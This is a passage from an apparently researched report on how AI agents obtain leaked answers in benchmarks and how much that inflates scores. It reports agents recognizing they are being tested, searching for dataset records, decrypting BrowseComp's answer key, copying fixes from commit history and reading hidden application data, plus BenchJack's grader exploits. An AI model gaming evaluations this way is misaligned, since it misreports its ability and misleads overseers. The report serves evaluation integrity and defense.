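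Answers probably also leaked from sources other than the copies on Hugging Face. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below scores with unrestricted search. Some of the later pages that evidently helped may have copied or discussed the questions, but others were presumably ordinary new sources, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. The filter also relied on dates in page metadata, and El Lahib and colleagues found that search engines' date filters let through a good deal of later information.

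Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspected that these agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews, which would have kept answers posted there from inflating the scores.

### Metadata, context and explicit answers

Finding a page about a benchmark is not the same as finding an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels, each with its own method of detection:

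- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or a likely host of its questions. The researchers match addresses against a list of text patterns, such as dataset names and exam-preparation sites.
- *Question-context leakage*: the agent retrieves the question's exact wording, or the passage it came from, without the answer. The researchers find the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divide its length by the length of the question.
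- *Explicit answer leakage*: the agent retrieves the question together with its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether both are present. A similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count, and neither does a medical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer.

On a sample of 160 questions checked by people, the judge found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms. The address patterns are much less precise because they include all of GitHub and ordinary words such as "question" and "test". A page about a blood test could therefore count as metadata leakage.

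Wang and colleagues ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. HLE-149 contains 149 checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The percentages in the second and third columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Questions with metadata leakage | Questions with an explicit answer | Score on all questions | Score on questions without metadata leakage | Difference in points |
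|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5% | 2.7% | 91.3% | 92.8% | −1.5 |
| MMLU (medical) | 29.8% | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | +0.6 |
| MedMCQA | 74.5% | 24.3% | 87.3% | 90.2% | −2.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 0.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | +3.0 |
| HLE-149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 24.8% | 20.8% | +4.1 |
| Medbullets | 31.9% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 74.4% | +1.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, which appears to be the difference for HLE-149. But the two scores in that row come from different sets of questions, and comparing them assumes that the sets are equally hard. The negative differences on MedQA and MedMCQA suggest that the sets often differ in difficulty, since a leak should not make an agent worse.

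The cases where the agent retrieved an explicit answer give a better idea of the possible inflation. On HLE-149, this happened on three questions, and the agent got all three right. If it would have failed all three without the leak, the leak added $3/149$, or about 2 percentage points. That is the most it could have added, unless the judge missed some cases.

On MedMCQA, leaks may have inflated the score by more than the headline figure. The agent retrieved explicit answers to 507 questions and got about 95% of those questions right. If it would otherwise have scored 90.2% on them, as it did on questions without metadata leakage, the leaks added about 1 point to its total score. If it would have scored only 72.5%, its result with search switched off, they added more than 5 points. Narrowing this range would require rerunning the agent with the leaks blocked.

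The timing of the agent's answers shows that it used what it found. On MedQA, its current answer was right in 8% of the turns in which it retrieved an explicit answer and in 90% of the turns that followed. The 8% figure is low partly because turns with no answer yet counted as wrong. Some websites listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, which misled the agent at first, but it could correct itself a turn or two later.

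Wang and colleagues also used a Cox model, a method from medical statistics for studying how long it takes until an event happens. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer, and time is the number of turns:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\; r_1^{\,x_1(t)}\; r_2^{\,x_2(t)}\; r_3^{\,x_3(t)}$$

The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance that the agent reaches the right answer at turn $t$ if it has not reached it before, and $h_0(t)$ is that chance without any leak. The variables $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ switch from 0 to 1 once the agent has encountered metadata, question context and an explicit answer, respectively, and the hazard is then multiplied by the matching factor $r_1$, $r_2$ or $r_3$. An explicit answer multiplied the hazard by between 2.2 and 8.9, depending on the benchmark, though the highest figure comes from HLE-149, which has only three leaked questions. Metadata alone was associated with a lower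 hazard on five of the six benchmarks, perhaps because the agent tends to reach such pages on questions it is already struggling with.

Frequent leakage doesn't necessarily inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search added only 2 points in total, including any gain from leaked answers. Valyu, a commercial agent, retrieved no MedQA answers, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, it retrieved answers to most of a sample of 100. Wang and colleagues report the figure as 65 questions in one place and 78% in another.

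### BrowseComp with and without filters

Contamination is harder to define for a benchmark meant to test searching. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that take a lot of browsing to find. An agent that finds an answer in a copy of BrowseComp has searched successfully, but it has skipped connecting scattered evidence.

Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, measured how much five open agents gained from this shortcut. They used a filter that stops agents from opening known hosts of benchmark data, including Hugging Face dataset pages and GitHub repositories, and any address that contains a benchmark's name. The filter applies the same rules to search queries and search results. They also restricted access to local files. To identify leaks in the unfiltered runs, they looked for suspicious queries and addresses, then had a language model check whether the returned text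 closely matched the question.

| Agent | All questions, no filter | All questions, with filter | Drop in points | Runs with leakage | Leaked questions, no filter | Leaked questions, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 68.6% | 65.9% | 2.7 | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% |
| BigBang-V1 | 70.2% | 69.6% | 0.6 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% |
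| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.3% | 70.8% | 0.5 | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 64.2% | 64.1% | 0.1 | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% |

The drop in the total depends on how often an agent finds leaks and how much it needs them:

$$\text{drop} \approx \text{share of runs with leakage} \times (\text{accuracy with leaks} - \text{accuracy without})$$

For Agents-A1, this gives $0.112 \times (91.6 - 46.5) \approx 5.1$ points. Apodex-mini lost almost nothing because it could answer most of its leaked questions anyway. In one published transcript, for example, the agent had already found the answer in independent sources before it guessed that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found the dataset record with the same answer.

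The five agents finish in the same order with and without the filter, but Agents-A1 falls behind Glasseeker-9B, the researchers' own model, which scored 61.6% with the filter on. That score includes up to four fresh starts on questions where Glasseeker ran out of turns, and its first-attempt score was 54.5%. The restarts make the new ranking less meaningful, but they don't cast doubt on the drop for Agents-A1. The filter may also have blocked some legitimate GitHub pages, so leaked answers may not account for all of the agents' drops.

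### Agents that recognize the test

Some agents look for the benchmark on purpose. In a transcript that Pang and colleagues published, an agent opened a Hugging Face record because it "might contain the answer directly", and the record did contain the answer. Another agent worked out which benchmark its question probably came from and searched for the raw data file.

According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's BrowseComp scores on March 6 after improving its detection of cheating. In the version of the test where several copies of the model worked together, the new checks flagged 11 answers. Anthropic extended its blocklist and reran those questions, and the model got 8 right without the leaks. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24 and penalized the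 model for questions it could solve on its own. Anthropic used this stricter method for the single-agent score, marking three more answers wrong without a rerun.

The changelog doesn't break down the 11 answers by how the model obtained them, but at least once the model decrypted the answer key. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, records that the model first realized it was taking a test and identified it as BrowseComp. Han and colleagues had warned in 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple gating or encryption. Encryption still keeps agents from finding the answers by accident, but it no longer stops a capable agent that tries to read them.

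Agents can also find answers in material published about earlier evaluations. Pang and colleagues found agents reading published logs in which other agents had solved the same questions. One log gave a previous agent's final answer next to a note that it was correct. Another agent found a case study in a research paper that described a failed attempt, a successful second attempt and the right answer. A third read a GitHub discussion in which someone had corrected the spelling of a BrowseComp answer, but the grader still marked that agent wrong.

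Han and colleagues recommend making search records available so that outsiders can check for contamination, as do Wang and colleagues. Han and colleagues also put the full logs of their own experiments on Hugging Face. Yet they warn that published logs can spread a benchmark's contents beyond the original source. Later agents may then find those logs when they search the web.

### What blocklists catch and miss

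The usual defence is a blocklist, a list of addresses that the search tool must not return or open. Anthropic's published blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam has 27 patterns, and the tool blocks any address that contains one of them. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and several homework-help services. Others block only the benchmark's own paper, a post on X, a Hacker News comment and a few blog articles. These narrow entries protect only against pages that someone already knows about.

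Anthropic therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flag apparent leaks. Staff checked the flagged runs and marked those with confirmed leaks as wrong. A later improvement to this process caught three more, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a similar precaution on a benchmark that blocks pages with test labels and models trained on those labels. Its designers could not be sure their blocklist was complete, so they had an AI judge audit all 60 runs. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, also used GPT-5 to inspect 46 runs. Every run it flagged contained real cheating, but it may have missed other cases.

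A filter can also check a page's content instead of its address. The search tool in *Search2Skill* (2026) discards any page that includes the original question, and also blocks Hugging Face and GitHub. Checking for the question catches copies on unknown sites, but an exact match would miss a translation or a paraphrase. A filter could also look for a canary string, a unique piece of text that designers put in a dataset so that developers can keep the dataset out of training data. That check is even easier to defeat. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA from which someone had removed the string.

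Search filters can't remove information a model learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that agents could answer up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools. Even with filtered search results, a score may therefore overstate how well an agent searches.

Blocking a site often removes legitimate evidence too. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measured this loss in a different setting, where the aim was to keep out pages planted to mislead the agent. The eight blocked sites, where anyone can post, had supplied 16.7% of the pages that one research agent retrieved over 176 queries. The agent did not search more to make up for the loss, so it worked from fewer sources and missed the expertise that some of the blocked pages contained.

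A total ban on web access is safer but removes even more useful information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports coding tests with no web fetching. Some bug reports in those tests link to images or other pages, so the agent may lose part of the problem description. The researchers accepted this because they considered the risk of leaks more serious.

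Sometimes a single blocklist cannot work for a whole benchmark. In *TaxoBench* (2026), agents find and organize the research papers on a topic, and the grader compares the result with a survey written by experts. An agent that finds that survey can copy its list of references. Across 504 runs, agents retrieved the survey used to grade them 119 times. They also retrieved other surveys from the benchmark 2,542 times when these were correct answers because the experts had cited them. Blocking all 72 surveys for every question would have removed many correct answers, so the blocklist has to change with each question.

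Evaluators can estimate how much a blocklist impairs legitimate search by also rerunning the questions on which the agent never found a leak. If accuracy on those questions falls by more than chance would explain, the list is blocking sources that the agent was supposed to use.

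## What leaks in browser and desktop tasks?

A blocklist controls which pages a search tool may return, but many agents operate a browser or a whole desktop. They click, type and open files, sometimes on a computer that also stores parts of the benchmark. They may also receive the screen's contents in a form that includes things a person would not see on the screen.

### Five views of the same screen

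Suppose the refund-desk agent has to use the shop's website instead of calling `get_order`. This is part of an invented page:

```
<p>Electric kettle, 64.00, delivered 2 March</p>
<input type="hidden" name="expected_decision" value="approve">
<button id="correct-choice">Approve refund</button>
<button id="other-choice">Reject refund</button>
```

A person sees a line of text and two buttons. An agent that reads the page source also sees the hidden field, which contains the ground truth, and the name of the first button, which also reveals it. Web developers routinely use hidden fields and element names, so neither would look unusual to someone checking the code.

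Harnesses can show an agent its environment in several ways, often more than one at a time:

| Format | What the agent gets | What a person might not see |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | An image of the screen | Usually nothing, unless the harness adds labels |
| Page source | The code of the web page | Hidden fields, element names, comments, collapsed text |
| Accessibility tree | A structured list of buttons, fields and text, designed for screen readers | Labels with no visible text, items outside the visible area |
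| Address bar | The current address, and often the power to open any other | Record numbers, pages that nothing links to, local files |
| File system | Files and programs, through a terminal or scripts | Set-up files, application databases, saved browser data |

Some additions to the observation help the agent without revealing an answer. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tests agents on VisualWebArena, a benchmark related to WebArena whose tasks involve images, and draws a numbered box around every element the agent can use. The agent can click an element by its number without working out its position, but it still has to decide which element to click.

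Scores are hard to compare if agents had different views of the screen. The leaderboard for OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, therefore shows whether an agent used the accessibility tree or could act by writing code. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026 without the accessibility tree or the ability to act by writing code.

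An agent can sometimes get information even when the benchmark leaves out the observation format that contains it. For example, an agent that controls the mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and read files there. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and estimated that about 15% of its tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Some models whose scaffolds included no code tool still installed software for editing spreadsheets.

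### Hidden application data

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks, which are longer than OSWorld's and take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. They use working copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. GPT-5.5 made meaningful use of code, application interfaces or files in 103 tasks, but of the visible screen in only 29. Claude Opus 4.7 made meaningful use of code, application interfaces or files in 82 tasks and of the screen in 87.

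GPT-5.5 extracted hidden application data in 16 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, mostly by reading data stored by the browser. The designers list these counts under unsafe behaviour but don't estimate how the extraction affected scores. The counts also don't show whether the data contained anything close to an answer.

In 43 of the tasks, the agent has to find information that the instructions leave out, which may be in an earlier form, a saved log or an application's database. At the refund desk, it would be fair for the agent to read a log of previous refunds but not the grader's expected decision, even if both were in the same database. Counting reads of hidden data therefore doesn't measure the number of leaks.

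The designers looked for ways to earn credit improperly through files, application interfaces, browser storage and project metadata. They used manual review, tests written by coding agents, and transcripts of trial runs. These searches are needed because a task's author normally sees the page as a person would.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that they had obtained high scores on eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports scores of 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. Many of the methods tampered with the grader or exploited its faults, but on WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA the agent could also access reference answers.

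In May, the team published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to look for such faults. They applied it to ten benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld but not GAIA.

WebArena stored each task's reference answer in a file that the agent's browser could open. For 335 of the 812 tasks, the grader checked only the text of the agent's final answer, so an agent could pass by copying the answer from the file. BenchJack passed all 812 tasks, but it also exploited weaknesses in the grading for some of them, so the leak alone does not explain its perfect score.

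Wang and colleagues' fixes put the answers in separate files and stop the browser from opening local files. BenchJack could still pass 52 tasks afterwards, but only because the grader matched text too leniently. Within three rounds of fixes, it could find no other way to cheat. Wang and colleagues describe the fixes as "merged or proposed", so people who run WebArena should check whether their copy includes them.

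*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that the maintainers of WebArena-Verified, a revised release of WebArena, audited the tasks and reference answers, made the grading deterministic and put the data under version control. None of these changes by itself limits which files a browser can open.

OSWorld exposed the reference files, such as a correctly edited spreadsheet, that its grader compares with the agent's work. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that the designers moved these files from Google Drive to public Hugging Face datasets because Google kept blocking downloads when demand was high. The agent's computer is connected to the internet, so an agent could download the finished file instead of producing it. Epoch AI had noted this possibility but knew of no case of a model doing so. The Berkeley paper's OSWorld fixes cover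 the grading and the virtual machine's settings but do not include hiding the reference files.

GAIA asks general questions that require browsing, reading files and combining facts. Its designers published the answers to a validation set for developers to use and withheld the answers to a separate test set. Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by a language model, reports that the audit used the published validation answers. If so, the audit's 98% came from answers that were deliberately public, and it has no bearing on scores from the withheld set.

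The audit shows that the benchmarks could be exploited. Wang and colleagues say they did not show frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that models might find some hard to devise. Their results justify repairing the benchmarks, but they are not evidence that any developer's WebArena, OSWorld or GAIA score came from reading the answers.

### Tasks taken from tutorials and forums

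Benchmark designers often find realistic tasks where people ask for help with software. OSWorld takes some of its tasks from forums and tutorials. In one task, recorded on Hugging Face, the agent has to copy the contents of a spreadsheet cell and search for them in Chrome. The record includes the source of the task, a forum thread about LibreOffice Calc clearing the clipboard. An agent that finds such a thread may be able to follow someone else's solution.

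The thread would exist without the benchmark, so reading it is not search-time contamination as Han and colleagues define it, although the task record that leads straight to the thread does come from the benchmark. Reading the thread is a leak only if the score is meant to show whether the agent can work out an unfamiliar program by itself. The agent must still carry out the steps either way, so a tutorial is less damaging than a finished reference file.

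*OSWorld 2.0* gives the agent tutorials in 22 of its tasks, such as a written guide to a visa form, a video about editing software, or finished slides whose style it has to copy. The tasks also draw on online tutorials and Reddit discussions, and the agent can search the open web. A public tutorial is unlikely to cover a whole task, though, because most tasks combine several applications with their own files and records.

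Web navigation tasks have a different shortcut. A search engine can supply the information the agent was supposed to find by using a website. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer, but did nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of 100 sampled tasks from WebVoyager, a popular benchmark that uses live websites. In their own tests, the researchers started agents on the relevant site and told them not to use Google.

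### Changes left by an earlier run

A website remembers what its users do. If the harness does not restore it between runs, the next agent starts where the last one stopped. In the notation used earlier, run $k$ then begins in the final state of run $k-1$:

$$s_0^{(k)} = s_T^{(k-1)}$$

Suppose one agent has correctly filed the fault report and refunded 64.00 for the kettle. The next agent given the task opens the order and reads "refund of 64.00 issued", which reveals both the decision and the amount. Because the grader checks only the final database and the agent's messages, the second agent could pass without handling the refund. If the first agent refunded the wrong amount, the second starts with that error in the database and may fail even if it works well. Browser history, filled-in forms and lists of recent files can carry information between runs in the same way.

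In WebArena and VisualWebArena, changes made during one task can carry over into the next. *Let's Think in Two Steps* traces this partly to task settings that are tied to particular containers, which makes it hard to reset the sites or run several copies. Some harnesses also failed to renew cookies and login sessions between runs, which left agents in unexpected states. In the cases the paper describes, leftover state seems to have hurt agents more often than it helped them, but it still made the results unreliable because an agent's score could depend on which tasks had run before.

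One reason to skip resets is to save time. Running VisualWebArena's 910 tasks took about 68 hours without full resets and 91 hours with them. After the researchers rewrote the code to run five environments in parallel, the same tasks took about 12 hours with resets.

Parallel runs can also interfere if two agents share a website. *OSWorld 2.0* gives each run its own identity through a browser cookie and stores the site's data and uploaded files under that identity. Several agents can then use one copy of the bank or email service without seeing each other's changes, and a reset removes both the data and the files.

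### Recorded demonstrations

Some benchmarks test agents on recordings instead of a running environment, which avoids resets and websites that change. The designers record a person completing a task and save the screen and the action at each step. The agent sees each saved screen and predicts the next action, and the grader compares this prediction with what the person did. Mind2Web (2023) does this for websites and AndroidControl (2024) for phone apps.

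This method is cheap and repeatable, but it keeps correcting the agent. Let $\bar{o}_t$ and $\bar{a}_t$ be the recorded screens and actions. In a live run, the agent acts on a history that includes its own actions. On a recording, it acts on

$$\bar{h}_t = (\bar{o}_0, \bar{a}_0, \bar{o}_1, \bar{a}_1, \dots, \bar{o}_t)$$

although some harnesses show only part of this history. Whatever the agent predicts at step $t$, the next screen is the one that the person reached by acting correctly.

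An agent at the refund desk might try to pay the refund before filing the fault report. The grader marks that step wrong, but the next screen shows the fault report already filed. The agent sees what it should have done and can get the remaining steps right. In a live shop, its first mistake would have failed the task.

The designers show the agent these screens on purpose, so this is not a leak if the score is only meant to measure the choice of single actions. The score becomes misleading when somebody reads it as the chance of completing a task. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right, each task has ten steps, and mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting all ten right is

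$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

or 35%. For a 90% chance of completing the whole task, it would need to get about 99% of steps right.

Mistakes are rarely independent, so step accuracy alone doesn't show how many tasks an agent completes perfectly. An agent that gets 90% of steps right on ten-step tasks could complete anywhere from none to 90% of the tasks perfectly, depending on whether it makes one mistake in every task or makes all its mistakes in one-tenth of them. A benchmark therefore needs to report whole-task results as well.

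### When a recording marks good actions wrong

Recordings can also understate ability, because there is often more than one way to complete a task. The agent might open the order by its number when the person used the customer's name. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a constructed example with two valid actions, only one of which appears in the recording. One agent chooses the recorded action 20% of the time and the other valid action 70% of the time, so it scores 20% on the recording but succeeds in 90% of live attempts. A second agent chooses the recorded action 40% of the time and the other valid action 10% of the time, so it scores twice as high on the recording but succeeds in only half of its live attempts.

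*ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on tasks for older adults, reduces this problem by recording several successful routes. It merges matching screens into a graph and links them by human actions. The agent passes if its actions lead to the final screen and it then declares the task finished. The agent can combine parts of different routes, but the graph has no link for a valid action that nobody recorded.

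Other designs keep a single recording but change the history the agent sees. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a "semi-online" test. If the agent's action matches the recorded one, the harness keeps the agent's own action and reasoning in the history; otherwise, it inserts the recorded step. This brings the history closer to what the agent would have in a live run, but the harness still puts the agent back on the recorded path after every mistake.

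*UI-S1* (2025) also keeps the model's own outputs as the model works through recorded tasks, and reports that the resulting measure tracks live performance better than earlier measures. This suggests that the supplied history of correct actions explains part of the gap between recorded and live scores.

### Recorded and live scores compared

Xue and colleagues moved Mind2Web's approach to live websites in 2025. They first checked 650 of the original tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference actions. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 original, rewritten and new tasks on 136 sites. People judged the results of six agents. The best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, and most of the others did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

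These scores were far below the roughly 90% that developers had reported on WebVoyager. WebVoyager also used live sites, so a move from recordings to live sites does not explain the drop. Xue and colleagues attribute it to WebVoyager's easier tasks, its search shortcuts and an automatic grader that often disagreed with people. The simple Google agent that solved 51% of the WebVoyager sample solved 22% of a sample from the new benchmark, and only 3% of the hard tasks in it.

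In a more direct comparison, *UItron* (2025) found the opposite. It tested the same models on recorded and live tasks in popular Chinese phone apps, and their live scores were consistently higher. The paper attributes this to a live agent's ability to explore and recover from mistakes. On its recordings, a task counts as solved only if every action matches the recorded person's, so the agent can fail by taking one harmless detour. Whole-task scores from recordings can therefore be too low, even though single-step accuracy makes an agent look more dependable than it is.

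## How much do leaks raise scores?

Score inflation is the score an agent gets with a leak minus the score it gets on the same tasks without it. It depends on more than the number of leaking tasks, because an agent may ignore a leaked answer, or read one that it could have worked out. A simple model multiplies three numbers:

$$S_{\text{leak}} - S_{\text{clean}} = e \times u \times f$$

Here $e$ is the share of tasks that expose the answer, $u$ is the chance that the agent uses an exposed answer, and $f$ is the chance that it would otherwise have failed. Suppose the refund desk has 100 tasks and the order record contains the expected decision in 40 of them. If the agent uses the leaked decision half the time, and would have failed half of those tasks on its own, the leak adds

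$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

or 10 points. The agent used a leaked answer on 20 tasks but gained only 10 passes.

The model assumes that a leaked answer always produces a pass. Here $f$ must be the rate at which the agent would otherwise fail the tasks where it uses the leak, not its failure rate on all tasks. An agent that routinely reads everything will see many answers it didn't need. If an agent looks for answers only when it is stuck, $f$ is close to 1, and the same 20 lookups add almost 20 points. Greater ability can therefore increase or reduce inflation, since a stronger agent is better at finding leaks but has fewer failures that a leak could turn into passes.

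A paired rerun measures the product directly, without estimating each factor. Search agents lost between 0.1 and 5.1 points in the BrowseComp reruns described earlier, and some coding agents have lost far more.

### Cursor's reruns

In Jain's 2026 study, an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max (the model at its highest reasoning setting) on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw each problem and transcript but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 57% of the runs, the agent had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. The commit-history searches mentioned earlier occurred in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. The study also included Cursor's own coding model, Composer 2.5.

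Cursor then reran its models in a stricter harness. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked network access except to listed package registries, so agents could still install software.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
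| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro. Chance is unlikely to explain the large drops on that benchmark, because the standard error of the difference for Opus 4.8 would be about 2 points even with one run per task.

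### Using a fix without needing it

The 63% and the 14-point fall both come from Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, so they can be compared directly. Runs that retrieved the fix supplied 63% of an 87.1% score, or about 55 points. Only 14 points disappeared when Cursor closed the leaks, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks anyway. In the terms of the simple model,

$$f \approx \frac{14.1}{0.63 \times 87.1} \approx 0.26$$

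Discarding every pass that used a fix would put the model's score at 32%, but it scored 73% when rerun without access to the fixes. A rerun is needed to measure how often an agent depended on a leak, because transcripts only show how often it used one.

The 14-point fall is still an imperfect measure of the leak. Part of it may come from the loss of legitimate help, since the strict harness also removed access to web documentation and the project's earlier history. On the other hand, Jain calls the network restriction a "best-effort control", and agents may still have got some fixes by installing later releases from the package registries, as CAISI had seen elsewhere.

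The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. The model tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. An inflation figure therefore applies to a specific combination of model, prompt and harness, and another team may get a different figure for the same model.

### Removing only the later commits

Rerunning a benchmark with only one leak blocked can fail to show how much leaks inflate scores, because the agent may find the answer another way. In a case from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent found the original fix for a Go program with a single search of the commit history, so blocking only web access would not have stopped it.

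In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) avoided the problem by switching off internet access in both conditions. They ran each model five times on all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, comparing the official containers with copies that lacked the later commits. The copies kept the earlier history and the same working files, so this comparison removes less legitimate help than Cursor's did.

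The table shows eight of the 17 models tested both ways. The ranks are among all 17.

| Model | Official containers | Later commits removed | Fall in points | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 1 → 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 | 3 → 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4 → 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | 0.6 | 5 → 3 |
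| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 | 6 → 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 7 → 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 9 → 11 |

Only four models' scores fell by more than 3 points. The other 13 changed by less than 2, with a few rising slightly, as ordinary variation between runs would produce. Qwen3-Coder Next lost the most, and its cleaned score is within a point of the 44.3% its developer published. The developer's figure was therefore probably free of this leak, but anyone who reran the model in the public containers would have got a score about 14 points too high.

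Gupta and colleagues also counted the tasks that a model passed after displaying the exact repair commit. GPT-5.4 did this on 5.3% of all tasks but lost only 3.3 points, so it would probably have passed some of them without seeing the commit. Opus 4.6 did it on 4.7% of tasks and lost 6.9 points, possibly because it also read the repair in ways the count excludes, such as comparing the code with a later branch.

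To test how much the leak's effect depends on the agent's habits, the team told four Qwen models to read the history of every file before editing it and to search all branches for each function named in the task. Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% with its usual prompt and 66.8% with the new one, against 49.7% in the cleaned containers. The leak's apparent effect therefore grew from under 2 points to about 17, though the leak itself was the same. Some of the 17 points may be a legitimate gain, because the new prompt also made the model read earlier history and the cleaned runs apparently used the usual prompt.

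For Opus 4.6, Gupta and colleagues measured a fall of 6.9 points with only the history closed, but Cursor measured a fall of less than 1 point with both the history and the web closed. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the difference, since both teams used the model's highest setting, but their prompts and tools differed. Jain concludes that newer models exploit these leaks much more than older ones. That is true of the Claude models in Cursor's harness, but the Amazon result shows that an older model can also exploit them heavily.

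Comparing a leaky score from one scaffold with a clean score from another does not isolate the leak's effect, because changing the scaffold can shift a score as much as many leaks do. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit unrelated to the government's CAISI, also caught agents using both routes to the fix on SWE-bench Pro, and closed them. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in a plain terminal scaffold and 50.7% in OpenAI's Codex, a 12-point difference that comes from the scaffold.

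*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing later commits, using the OpenClaw agent. None scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller falls could be chance, but chance alone would probably have raised some scores. In Cursor's tests on the same benchmark, Opus 4.7 lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points, depending on its reasoning setting.

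The largest fall was on Commit0, where an agent must rewrite code that the designers have removed from a software library. The original code was still in the commit history. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports the scores of five affected models before and after the maintainers removed that history. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the other four each lost about 12.5 points. MiniMax-M2.5's average time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, presumably because it now had to write the code. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests about 16 tasks. With 16 tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 would have lost five and each of the others two, so the smaller falls are weak evidence on their own.

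### How common are misleading passes?

Reruns are expensive, so most evidence about other benchmarks comes from reading transcripts. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs, mostly by Claude Opus 4.8, and the share of passing runs they flagged varied widely between benchmarks. It was highest on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, at 67.0% (331 of 494). In most of the flagged runs, the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution instead of deriving one. The rate was 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi-k2.6, the two models tested.

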